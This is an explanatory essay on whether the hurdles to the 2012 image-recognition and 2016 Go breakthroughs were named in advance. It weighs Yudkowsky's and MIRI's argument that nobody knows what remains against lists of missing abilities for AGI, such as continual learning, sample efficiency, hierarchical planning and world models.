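# Were the obstacles to image recognition and Go named in advance, and can the remaining obstacles to AGI be?

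## What counts as naming a hurdle in advance

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive, and much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can name the remaining obstacles. They often cite two earlier successes. In 2012 a program from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

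People draw opposite lessons from the breakthroughs in image recognition in 2012 and Go in 2016. The entry *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists both as evidence that AI researchers are good at getting past obstacles, while granting that nobody knows whether any remain. Others ask why we should trust experts about what AGI still needs if they thought Go was a decade away. Both arguments depend on whether people knew beforehand what the obstacles were. We can check this against the historical record, but we first need some agreement on what would count as knowing.

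### The two events

The photograph contest ran every year from 2010. Each team got more than a million photographs to learn from, each labelled with one of 1000 categories, and then had to label new photographs whose answers the organisers kept back. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the contest's closest forerunner had only 20 categories and about 20,000 images. The new contest became the standard benchmark because every team was tested on the same photographs, at a scale nobody had tried before.

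A program could make five guesses per photograph, and the usual score was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) gives 15.3% for their winning entry, now known as AlexNet, and 26.2% for the runner-up. People remember the 2012 result for the size of the improvement, but AlexNet was still far from human accuracy. A trained person misses about 5%, and according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the first program to do better was the 2015 winner, at 3.57%.

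Go is a contest for territory on a board of 19 by 19 lines. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per turn, against 35 in chess. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but the methods that worked for chess did not work for Go, and Go programs stayed at amateur level for years afterwards. Go therefore came to represent the abilities that chess had turned out not to require. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, called it "the Mount Everest of game AI" in an interview with Fast Company Middle East (2026). AlphaGo won its 2016 match against Lee Sedol four games to one.

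Both programs relied on neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers so that each layer works on the output of the one before. The weights start out random, and the network then processes examples from its training data, such as a photograph with its label or a Go position with the move an expert chose. For each example, a procedure called backpropagation works out how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, and the computer adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. It then goes through the training data again.

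AlexNet had 60 million weights, which was large for 2012, and Krizhevsky and colleagues expected better results simply from faster processors and bigger datasets. This is scaling, which means improving a system by adding computation, data and model size while keeping the method broadly the same. Much of the current debate about AGI is over how far scaling can go.

### Milestones, hurdles and AGI

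A milestone is a publicly checkable achievement by an AI system, such as beating a top Go professional. A hurdle is a technical problem that keeps current methods from reaching a milestone. A problem can therefore stop being a hurdle if the milestone or the available methods change.

A milestone can be checkable without being meaningful. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a 2023 essay, gives the example of "the first published book of fiction by a computer". A simple program called Racter had already met that milestone by 1984 with a volume of stories and poems, which found a publisher mainly because a computer had written it. The photograph contest and the Go match were much better in this respect, because a hidden answer key settled the contest and the rules of the game settled the match.

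AGI has neither. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten abilities worth 10% each, and gives GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen (2023) means something more drastic, a system that transforms the world as humanity did, by working out how to work things out. At the other extreme, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in September 2026, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI arrived with the first large language models (networks that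 learn by predicting the next word of a text), because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things.

What counts as a hurdle to AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Hendrycks and colleagues include long-term memory in their list of ten abilities and call it a critical weakness of current systems. For Agüera y Arcas it cannot be a hurdle, because by his definition AGI is already here. In the same month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* similarly notes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are hard to compare if the forecasters mean different things by it. The rough definition, the full range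 of human intellectual work, is good enough for most purposes, as long as one checks which definition the author of each list of missing abilities had in mind.

### Four tests

Plenty of people said before 2016 that computers would find Go hard. That alone is not naming a hurdle. A statement earns the description if it meets four conditions:

1. Somebody wrote it down before the milestone.
2. It picks out a particular technical problem.
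3. An outsider could tell whether anyone had overcome that problem.
4. The problem turned out to matter to how the success came about.

The condition about dates guards against hindsight. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that history books make the past look predictable by laying out the signs we now know were important, whereas people at the time did not know which signs those were. Accounts by the winning side need particular care. In their 2017 prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues write that most vision researchers had believed a vision system needed careful design by hand, and had assumed that a network learning only from labelled examples would never succeed. This may well be accurate, but they were describing their opponents five years after the contest, so their account can't replace what the vision researchers themselves wrote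 before 2012.

A remark about Go from early 2016 may come too late to count. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015, and the speaker may have heard the news.

A dated statement also makes it harder to commit the opposite mistake of forgetting that a problem once looked serious. *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a familiar cycle in which someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, someone else writes a program that passes it, and everybody decides that the test never required intelligence.

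The conditions about being specific and recognisable are easiest to see in two complaints about Go programs. The first is that computers lack intuition. The mathematician I. J. Good made a respectable version of this complaint in 1965, which appears in the Wikipedia article *Computer Go*. He thought the principles of Go were "more qualitative and mysterious" than those of chess and more dependent on judgment, and he expected Go to be harder to program. This was an excellent forecast, but it is close to useless as a description of a technical problem because it doesn't identify anything a programmer could build or an observer could measure. Even AlphaGo's victory does not settle whether computers lack intuition, since one person can say the program plainly had some and another that it only calculated.

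The other complaint is that there is no fast, reasonable evaluation function for Go. An evaluation function is a rule that scores a game position without playing the game out. A program that looks ahead needs one because it usually cannot search to the end of the game and must judge who is winning at the point where it stops. In *Counting the Score* (2002), Müller described search with a fast evaluation of the full board as the standard way to build a game-playing program, and observed that many early Go programs chose their moves without any such evaluation. An outsider can check whether a function is fast by timing it, and whether it is reasonable by comparing its scores with who went on to win or by counting the wins of a program that uses it. People can still disagree about how accurate the function must be, but there is far less room for argument than there is over intuition.

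Relevance is the only one of the four conditions that can't be judged until the milestone has been reached. For Go, there is at least promising evidence that evaluation was a relevant hurdle, since Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo a network specifically for evaluating positions. For AGI, we can't judge relevance yet. A 2026 list of missing abilities can be dated, specific and checkable but still be about the wrong things. That is why it helps to study older cases, where all four conditions can be applied.

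### Cleared, bypassed, left standing

A named hurdle can meet one of three fates by the time somebody reaches the milestone.

A named hurdle may be cleared, meaning that somebody solves the problem as stated. For example, a family can't get a piano into its new flat because the front door is too narrow, so a carpenter widens the door frame and the piano fits through.

A hurdle may be bypassed when another method makes the problem irrelevant. Suppose villagers cannot sell their apples in the town across a river because the river is too wide for them to bridge. If somebody starts a ferry, they can sell their apples there even though they still cannot build a bridge.

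The hurdle may also remain unsolved when the milestone is reached. Suppose a student of Spanish is sure that conversation will be impossible without a command of the subjunctive. A year later the student chats happily with the neighbours but often gets the subjunctive wrong. The weakness is real and still causes the odd misunderstanding, but it was never what prevented conversation.

Someone who named a hurdle that was later cleared understood the problem. If the hurdle was bypassed instead, the person who named it may have understood the methods of the day very well but failed to imagine a different one. That is a more forgivable error than mistaking a minor difficulty for a barrier.

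Whether a hurdle was cleared or bypassed can also depend on how it was worded. If the villagers had complained that they couldn't get apples across the river, the ferry would have cleared their hurdle. It bypassed the hurdle only because they had asked for a bridge. Similarly, "nobody can write down good rules for judging a Go position" and "no program can judge a Go position well" sound alike, but a network that learns to judge positions from examples bypasses the first and clears the second. A paraphrase can easily change the result, so the original wording is worth checking.

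### What, how and when

When people ask whether anyone predicted a breakthrough, they may mean whether anyone knew what made the task hard, how someone would solve it, or when. A person can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

Researchers can know what obstacle they face without knowing how long it will take to overcome. According to Silver and colleagues, people had believed that a computer victory over a professional Go player was at least a decade away. If so, they were badly wrong about the timing. That error doesn't show that Go programmers misunderstood what was holding their programs back, though people often draw that conclusion.

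Image recognition shows that predicting which method will work is different from predicting when. Several research groups in the 1980s already had layered networks and backpropagation, which were much of the eventual method. The results disappointed, and many researchers concluded that networks with many layers were too difficult to train. Krizhevsky and colleagues later judged that the networks had needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation. Someone who predicted in 1988 that neural networks would succeed was right about the method but could still have waited more than twenty years to see it happen.

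Forecasts of AGI also mix the question of how it will be built with the question of when. Hassabis (2026) addresses how in *From games to biology and beyond*, where he expects a combination of models of the world, AlphaGo's search and planning techniques, and the use of specialised tools to prove critical for AGI. Two months later, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported his view that AGI could arrive in four years or even sooner, and attributed it to his growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. Getting from the path to a date requires a separate premise about how long the rest of the path is and how fast people are moving along it. Hassabis may have good grounds for that premise, but the 1980s show the risk of taking it for granted.

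There are three competing views about what still stands between current systems and AGI. Yudkowsky holds that nobody knows which hurdles remain, because people are unlikely to understand enough to list them before all of them have been overcome. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that people can already name the missing abilities and measure how far current systems fall short on each. Others hold that no remaining obstacle needs a fundamentally new idea, so AGI could come at any time from methods already in use. Benson-Tilsen, who rejects this third view, calls it the "no blockers" intuition.

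## The view that nobody knows which hurdles remain

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote his 2017 essay for people who thought it too early to work on those dangers because AGI was decades away. He asked how they could tell that it was far off, but he didn't claim that it was close.

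He argued that to know this, they would have to know which pieces of the puzzle were missing and how hard each would be to find, and that people rarely understand that much before they have finished the puzzle.

Yudkowsky thinks a researcher who says AGI is fifty years away is mostly reporting the feeling of not seeing how to build it. That feeling is a poor guide to the date, because inventors have it when an invention is fifty years away and often still have it when the invention is two years away.

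People who think nobody knows which hurdles remain may also be the wrong people to ask. An invention arrives when the best-informed group works out how to make it, while everyone else judges how far off it is by what they themselves know. To people outside the leading project, more of the problem looks unsolved than actually is.

AI researchers also often point out how hard it is to get good results from existing systems. Yudkowsky accepts this, but replies that nobody will have to build AGI with the tools of 2017. After asking around on Twitter, he guessed that one graduate student could by then do in a week almost anything the whole field had been able to do with neural networks five years earlier. People at the frontier will always find their work hard, because companies pay them to do whatever is hard that year.

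These are good reasons to distrust anyone who is sure that AGI is decades away and, as Yudkowsky accepts, equally good reasons to distrust anyone who is sure it is two years away. He suspects that the best forecasters of past inventions said "could be tomorrow, could be decades" all along. But these reasons concern dates, and whether people know what is missing is a separate question that needs its own evidence. The essay's two main historical examples, Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi, are a good place to look for that evidence.

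### What Wright and Fermi knew

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years later. We know of the remark only from later recollections, which disagree. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* reports that Wilbur confessed to the fifty-year version in 1908. Mississippi State University quotes a different prediction, that men would fly but not "within our lifetime", and adds that Orville came to remember it as a thousand years. MIRI repeats the thousand-year version in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It. Wilbur was far too pessimistic in every version, so the discrepancy doesn't weaken Yudkowsky's point.

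A lecture that Wilbur gave to a society of engineers in September of the same year does count against it. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wright (1901) sorted the difficulties of flight into three classes: building the wings, powering the machine, and balancing and steering it in the air. He thought the first two were already solved "to a certain extent", and said that once the third was solved, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". He already had a promising solution to the third. Earlier glider pilots had kept their balance by shifting their bodies, but the Wrights twisted the wings so that the two ends met the wind at different angles. They had tried this in 1900, found that it worked better, and used it again in their 1903 aeroplane.

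In the year of his gloomy prediction, Wilbur publicly named the main hurdle, specifically enough for anyone to check. He was right that it mattered, but he did not know how long it would take to overcome.

Wright's list did have a gap, because one of the two problems he counted as more or less solved was still giving trouble. According to the published tables, a wind of about 21 miles per hour should have held up the 1900 glider with its wings tilted at 3 degrees. In practice, the wings had to tilt nearly 20 degrees, even in a wind of 25 miles per hour. Wright suspected that the wings were too flat, that the cloth leaked air, or that the tables were wrong.

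Octave Chanute, the engineer who introduced the lecture, recalled that anyone who looked into flight used to conclude that the great obstacle was the lack of a light enough motor. The lightest steam engine weighed 60 pounds per horsepower in 1886, and by 1901 the figure was 10. Motor weight had been a real hurdle, but clearing it still left people unable to fly.

In a similar case, Yudkowsky reports that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. A neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and if the split releases enough new neutrons, they can split further nuclei and keep the reaction going. But in early 1939 nobody at Columbia University, where Fermi worked, had yet detected those new neutrons.

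The physicist Leo Szilard, who wanted the whole subject kept secret from the Germans, recalls in his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi's first response to him was "Nuts!" When a colleague asked what he meant, Fermi answered that there was a remote possibility, about 10%, that splitting uranium released neutrons, and that a chain reaction could then of course be made. His doubt was about one measurable fact. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn looked for the neutrons and saw them within an afternoon, using a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with a borrowed $2,000. Fermi's own experiment showed them too. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, by the end of the month Fermi had told the US Navy about possible controlled and explosive reactions, though he cautioned that the data might not yet allow accurate predictions.

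So Fermi's pessimism lasted only weeks, and he knew exactly what would change his mind. Szilard is a better example for Yudkowsky's argument. He thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and then looked for an element that could sustain one, as MIRI recounts in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of If Anyone Builds It. In December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent application. A few weeks later he heard that uranium nuclei split. Szilard had probably thought about this obstacle for longer than anyone alive, and he still misjudged how close the answer was.

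The physicists then met new obstacles as they worked. Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson tested uranium in water, found that the uranium released more neutrons than it absorbed, and were inclined to think the question was settled. A visitor, George Placzek, pointed out that the water absorbed too many neutrons, and that with less water the uranium would absorb more of them. Szilard turned to graphite. By the summer of 1940, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive, physicists could state the problem fairly clearly but couldn't yet say whether a chain reaction was achievable.

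Wright and Fermi each identified the crucial difficulty while it was still unsolved, so neither story supports the strong claim that people learn what is missing only at the end. The stories do support the weaker claim that even the best-informed people tend to miss some hurdles and can't predict from a good list of them when they will finish.

Yudkowsky could reply that outsiders can't tell which expert has the right list. In 1901, for example, some people were still worrying about motors. Yudkowsky makes much the same point about AGI when he notes that unproven theories already exist and any one of them might be correct. I think this is a better argument than the one about the unfinished puzzle, because of the conditions for naming a hurdle, only relevance can't be checked in advance. Trying to judge relevance still isn't hopeless. Chanute, who knew the field well, told the same audience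 that stability was the next important problem. But we can't tell from two stories how often such judgments turn out right, particularly when both come from inventions that worked.

### The question to the panel

Yudkowsky also describes a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment they were very confident could not be done in the next two years.

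After a silence, two panellists offered answers. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences containing a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. Programs were then getting 50 to 60% right, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90% within two years. A few months later one reached about 70%, and later programs scored well above the panellist's threshold.

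Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that people who spoke confidently of AGI being distant had no detailed model of how AI would progress, since anyone who can say what AI won't do in ten years should find it easy to say what it won't do in two.

This is a fair challenge, but its wording makes it harder than it looks. He asked for the *least* impressive impossible thing, and finding that exact limit is much harder than naming something safely out of reach. Most people are certain that they won't run a marathon in under two and a half hours next year. If asked for the slowest time they are certain they can't manage, they will hesitate too, but that doesn't mean they were wrong about two and a half hours.

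The question was also about dates. Both answers were milestones with a deadline, and neither panellist had to explain what made the task difficult. Someone could understand well why robots drop plates and still not want to bet on what robots will be able to do within two years.

A survey of 352 AI researchers gives Yudkowsky firmer support. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, ran it with several colleagues. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer gave a 50% chance of this within 121 years. They asked others the same about every *task*, and the answer was 44 years. Part of the gap may come from the order of the questions, since the first group had just given dates for particular occupations and may have felt obliged to put "all occupations" later still. Even so, a forecast that moves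 by 77 years when the wording changes can't be well founded.

The same researchers did better on nearer and more definite questions. The survey also asked about 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which reviewed the results after ChatGPT came out, concludes that on the broadest view they had judged the pace of progress "just right". So people can have a reasonable sense of how AI will progress over the next few years but almost no idea when it will be complete.

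### Flying blind and still confident

*But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, MIRI's 2025 version of the argument, is about AI far more capable than people, but the argument applies just as well to AGI. It describes the field as "flying blind". According to MIRI, nobody knows whether no real obstacles remain and small adjustments to current methods will be enough, or whether someone will need another insight as important as the one behind AlexNet. MIRI expects researchers to get past any obstacles there are, as they did with image recognition, Go and chatbots. It also points out how much the field has grown. Private investment in AI was over twenty times higher in 2025 than in 2012, and there were about six times as many research teams.

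Someone can be very unsure what the obstacles are and still be confident that people will overcome them. A plumber on the way to a house she has never visited can be fairly sure that she will fix the pipes, even though she doesn't know what is wrong with them. MIRI draws a similar distinction between easy calls and hard calls. Szilard was right when he warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but as *If Anyone Builds It* points out, he could not have added that the first one would be ready to test in six years.

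MIRI's examples don't justify confidence about the remaining obstacles, because they are all obstacles that researchers did overcome. A list like that can't show how often researchers fail or how long success usually takes. It would be more informative to start with the problems that AI researchers were working on in, say, 1990, and count how many have been solved since. Past successes are also a better guide when new problems resemble old ones, and if nobody knows which obstacles remain, nobody can be sure that they do.

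The examples also don't suggest that researchers overcome obstacles quickly. MIRI notes that computers struggled for decades to tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a car, and nineteen years passed between Deep Blue's victory at chess and AlphaGo's at Go. The extra money and people are a good reason to expect faster work today, but how soon the work will be finished still depends on how much is left, which MIRI thinks nobody knows.

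MIRI also knows somewhat more about the remaining hurdles than it claims. It says that in July 2025 AIs still had trouble with long-term memory and consistent planning, for instance when playing the video game Pokémon, and it expects the labs to find designs that do better. Those are hurdles, even if loosely described. MIRI doesn't know whether there are others beyond them. Read this way, its two claims are reasonably consistent. Researchers can identify the nearest obstacles and have a good record with obstacles of that kind, but nobody knows how many more there are.

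### Problems that grow

If nobody knows what is left, the remaining work could be smaller or larger than people think. MIRI's examples in *If Anyone Builds It* all suggest that it is smaller. In 2021 forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049. A year later they expected it in 2037, and a year after that in 2033. Forecasters with excellent records in past tournaments gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it in July 2025.

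Steve Newman, a programmer who writes about AI, argues in Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* that people cannot see the full size of some problems until they have solved parts of them. His main example is the self-driving car, whose difficulties engineers have to discover in order. They cannot test a car among windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane, and it won't cover enough miles to encounter many fire engines until it can cope with rubbish. Newman knew of nobody who had foreseen that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that one would drive into a construction area and stop in wet concrete. He was writing in 2023, sixteen years after a race for driverless cars had made the problem look nearly solved.

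Cancer research went the same way. Researchers looked for drugs that would attack cancer cells, found that what worked for one patient failed for another, and realised that cancer was a large family of diseases. Treatments improved enormously while the problem kept getting bigger. Newman expected the same of AGI, so he thought that people who judged how far away it was from what AI could already do would usually set the date too early.

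Driverless cars have improved since he wrote, and Waymo now runs a commercial driverless taxi service in several cities. The long tail of awkward situations delayed driverless taxis by years but didn't prevent them.

Newman's argument is a useful corrective, but he goes too far in concluding that estimates based on current abilities are *always* likely to be optimistic. The Metaculus forecasters making estimates while he was writing kept having to bring their dates forward. He also accepts that particular tasks can turn out much easier than expected. People once assumed that a computer would need general intelligence to play chess well, but it didn't. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that early successes in AI tend to come in the tasks whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

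AGI may well be more like driving than chess, because a system that has to do the full range of human intellectual work can't avoid the awkward parts. That is a reason to expect some unpleasant surprises, though researchers may already have allowed for enough of them.

### Could anything prove it wrong?

The view that nobody knows which hurdles remain is hard to disprove because it allows for AGI next year or in 2070. Either date could be explained by saying that nobody realised how few or how many hurdles were left. An accurate and complete list of the hurdles written today would count against the view, but we would only find out that it was complete once AGI existed.

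Yudkowsky made one prediction that we can check sooner. He expected that, until AGI was very near, each breakthrough would leave people about as unsure as before how many more they needed. He also expected no event to settle the argument in the way that a fire alarm settles whether to leave a building. His comparison comes from a 1968 experiment in which most groups of students stayed in a room as it filled with smoke, apparently because nobody wanted to be the first to look frightened.

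Grace (2021) disputes this in *Beyond Fire Alarms*. She doesn't think people usually wait for an alarm, even in a real fire. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, someone else goes to look, and concern grows or fades as they talk. She expects evidence and discussion about AI to build up in the same way until AGI arrives. Her examples of such evidence from 2021 include AI that could write code and a survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

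So far each of them has been partly right. Yudkowsky imagined sceptics near the end objecting that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, so people have had to drop those two objections, and in that respect they know more than they did in 2017. But they still disagree about what is missing. Nvidia's chief executive thinks AGI is already here, while Hendrycks and colleagues have a list of abilities that current systems lack. Grace's evidence shows that AI has become more capable and that more people are worried about it, but it doesn't show how many hurdles are left.

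She advises choosing measurable benchmarks before there is social pressure to explain them away, and publishing how far AI is from meeting them. This requires deciding which abilities are worth measuring, and Yudkowsky doubts that anybody understands AGI well enough to do that.

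## The view that the missing abilities can be named now

Some researchers think people already understand AGI well enough to list what current systems lack. Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from psychology. For over a century, psychologists have given people many mental tests and looked at which scores tend to rise and fall together. They used these patterns to classify human abilities in what is known as the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Hendrycks and colleagues turned this theory into a test for machines.

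### A score out of 100

The authors divide each ability's ten points among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for working out a hidden rule, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people know or believe, one for planning and one for adapting to feedback. Each skill has sample tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and a person judges whether the system can do them. Companies sometimes train their systems on questions very like those in a well-known test, so the authors recommend rewording questions or making up similar ones.

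| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The 43 points that GPT-5 lacked vary widely in importance, so its score of 57% doesn't mean that researchers had finished 57% of the work. Seven were for speed, including one for drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Ten were for storing long-term memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues call perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They warn that a system with 90 points but no long-term storage would still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores alongside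 the total.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, rates this definition highly for fixing its ten headings in advance. Nobody can then drop memory from the list because a new system is bad at it. But the paper finds it unclear whether a system must show an ability unprompted or only when someone prompts it. A human assistant who has learnt a new format for the accounts, by contrast, will use it next month without a reminder.

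In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although several stronger systems had come out. One of Hendrycks's co-authors, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, disputed the Nvidia chief executive's claim that AGI had arrived and then pointed to his own list of ten requirements, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester thinks several of these requirements describe something closer to superintelligence.

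### Shorter lists

Demis Hassabis words his list of missing abilities differently from one interview to the next, but much of it stays the same. In January 2025 he mentioned reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistent performance and the ability to invent scientific hypotheses. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he named continual learning, memory, and reasoning that doesn't fail on elementary logic just after solving a hard maths problem.

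By June he was stressing that a longer context, which lets a system work with more text at once, would not be enough. According to 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), he said that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, also need to consolidate and retain their memories. He wanted the next systems to start posing questions as well as answering them.

AI Frontiers counts Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for recognising images, among the researchers who argue that AI may need more fundamental advances before it understands how physical objects behave.

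In a 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel concluded that the fundamental problem with language models was their lack of continual learning. He wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to help with the show, for example by tidying transcripts and picking out clips, and he rated them 5 out of 10 at this.

All these lists pass the test on dates, but nobody can judge yet whether the items on them will matter. For now we can only ask whether each item names a specific technical problem, and whether an outsider could tell that someone had solved it.

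### Continual learning

Continual learning means keeping and building on what a system learns during use, without a separate round of training. Companies normally stop adjusting a language model's weights before they release it, though the model can still use whatever is in the current conversation. When Patel wrote essays with one, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs and improved once it had seen how he rewrote them. It lost everything it had picked up about his taste when the session ended.

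Users can write down what went wrong and give the model the notes next time. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil a longer page of instructions. Notes also leave things out. The coding assistant Claude Code summarises long sessions to save space, and Patel found that it would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on because the summary omitted the reason for it.

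Patel's test is to hire an AI video editor and see whether, after six months, it understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. This is slow, but anyone who has employed an editor could judge the result. Hendrycks and colleagues use quicker tests, in which the tester mentions a grocery list or shows the system a film, then asks about it later that day or the following week.

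Those tests are also easier to pass. A program that saves old conversations to a file and searches it could probably recite the grocery list without getting any better at editing video. Hendrycks and colleagues say that looking up facts in a database is no substitute for real learning, but a tester who relied only on the sample questions might still award the points.

Continual learning is a reasonably specific technical problem, but not everyone thinks it is one big missing piece. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's essay, thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. AI systems can do this too, through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Greenblatt argues that they are only worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt. He also thinks something else limits AI in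 most useful tasks. If so, continual learning could be a real weakness and remain one when AGI arrives.

In October 2026, 24matins still counted it among the unsolved problems. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. One difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls this "totally curable". Curing it would remove one obstacle to Patel's video editor, but a system that forgets nothing can still be slow to learn.

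### Learning from a few examples

People need much less practice than AI does. *35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5* gives the examples of learning to drive in a few dozen hours, settling into a new job, finding the trick that solves a difficult maths problem, and spotting the rule in a visual puzzle after seeing two cases. The essay suggests that these may be different abilities, crudely grouped under the usual label "sample efficiency".

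The tests for an ability are much clearer than its label. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Hendrycks and colleagues use for adaptation, someone sorts cards without being told the rule and learns only whether each choice was right. GPT-5 got no points for this. In the ARC-AGI puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of images, works out the rule that turns the first image in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new image.

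AI was still worse than people at ARC-AGI puzzles in October 2025. By August 2026, the best verified score on the second version of the test was about 92%, according to Green Flag Digital's *August 2026* (2026). A third version puts AI systems in unfamiliar environments, where they have to learn what to do by trial and error. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on this version, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By August, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, was far ahead of its rivals on the same test.

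Progress on the tests has been fast, but a system may need enormous amounts of training before it can solve a puzzle from two examples. In 2025 Benson-Tilsen proposed a stricter test, in which a system must match the language models of the day with 1/300 of the training data. He also saw that someone could get round it by training a small model on the inner workings of a large one and then announcing that the small model had needed hardly any data.

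AI Frontiers describes an engineer who enlarged ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic. A person would hardly notice the difference, but the models did much worse. They had probably been having trouble seeing the pictures, so some of their failures may not have reflected a problem with learning. Anyone who blamed every failure on poor reasoning would have named the wrong obstacle.

### Hierarchical planning

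A plan is hierarchical when its steps need plans of their own. To organise a wedding, someone has to book a venue, and to choose one they have to call several and compare them. If the only good venue is free in June but not May, many of the other plans have to change.

Hassabis said in January 2025 that AI lacked hierarchical planning. Nine months later, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for planning. Their sample task is to arrange a 14-day trip to three European cities, only some of which have direct flights between them, with a stop to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The planner has all the facts at the start and doesn't have to deal with anything going wrong on the way. Hassabis presumably had something harder in mind, but an outsider can't tell how much harder from the term "hierarchical planning".

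Patel offers a better test, although he presents it as a test of computer use. He asks whether an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices and submit the form. In June 2025 he gave even odds that an AI would be able to do this by 2028. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, had told him to expect AI that could do people's taxes by the end of 2026.

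Agents have improved a great deal since then. 24matins reported that by October 2026 they could carry out several actions in a row, use tools and make some decisions during a task, and that this was part of why Hassabis had brought his date forward. Even so, hierarchical planning is the vaguest of these items. A person could honestly say that GPT-5 had it in 2025, or that it will be missing until an AI can run a project for a month.

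### World models

A world model lets a system predict what will happen around it, for example that a glass will fall if someone pushes it off a table. Researchers at Meta test this with IntPhys 2, a benchmark made up of videos of physically possible and impossible events. In October 2025, AI Frontiers reported that the best models could tell the two apart only slightly more often than by guessing. An outsider could easily recognise an improvement on that result.

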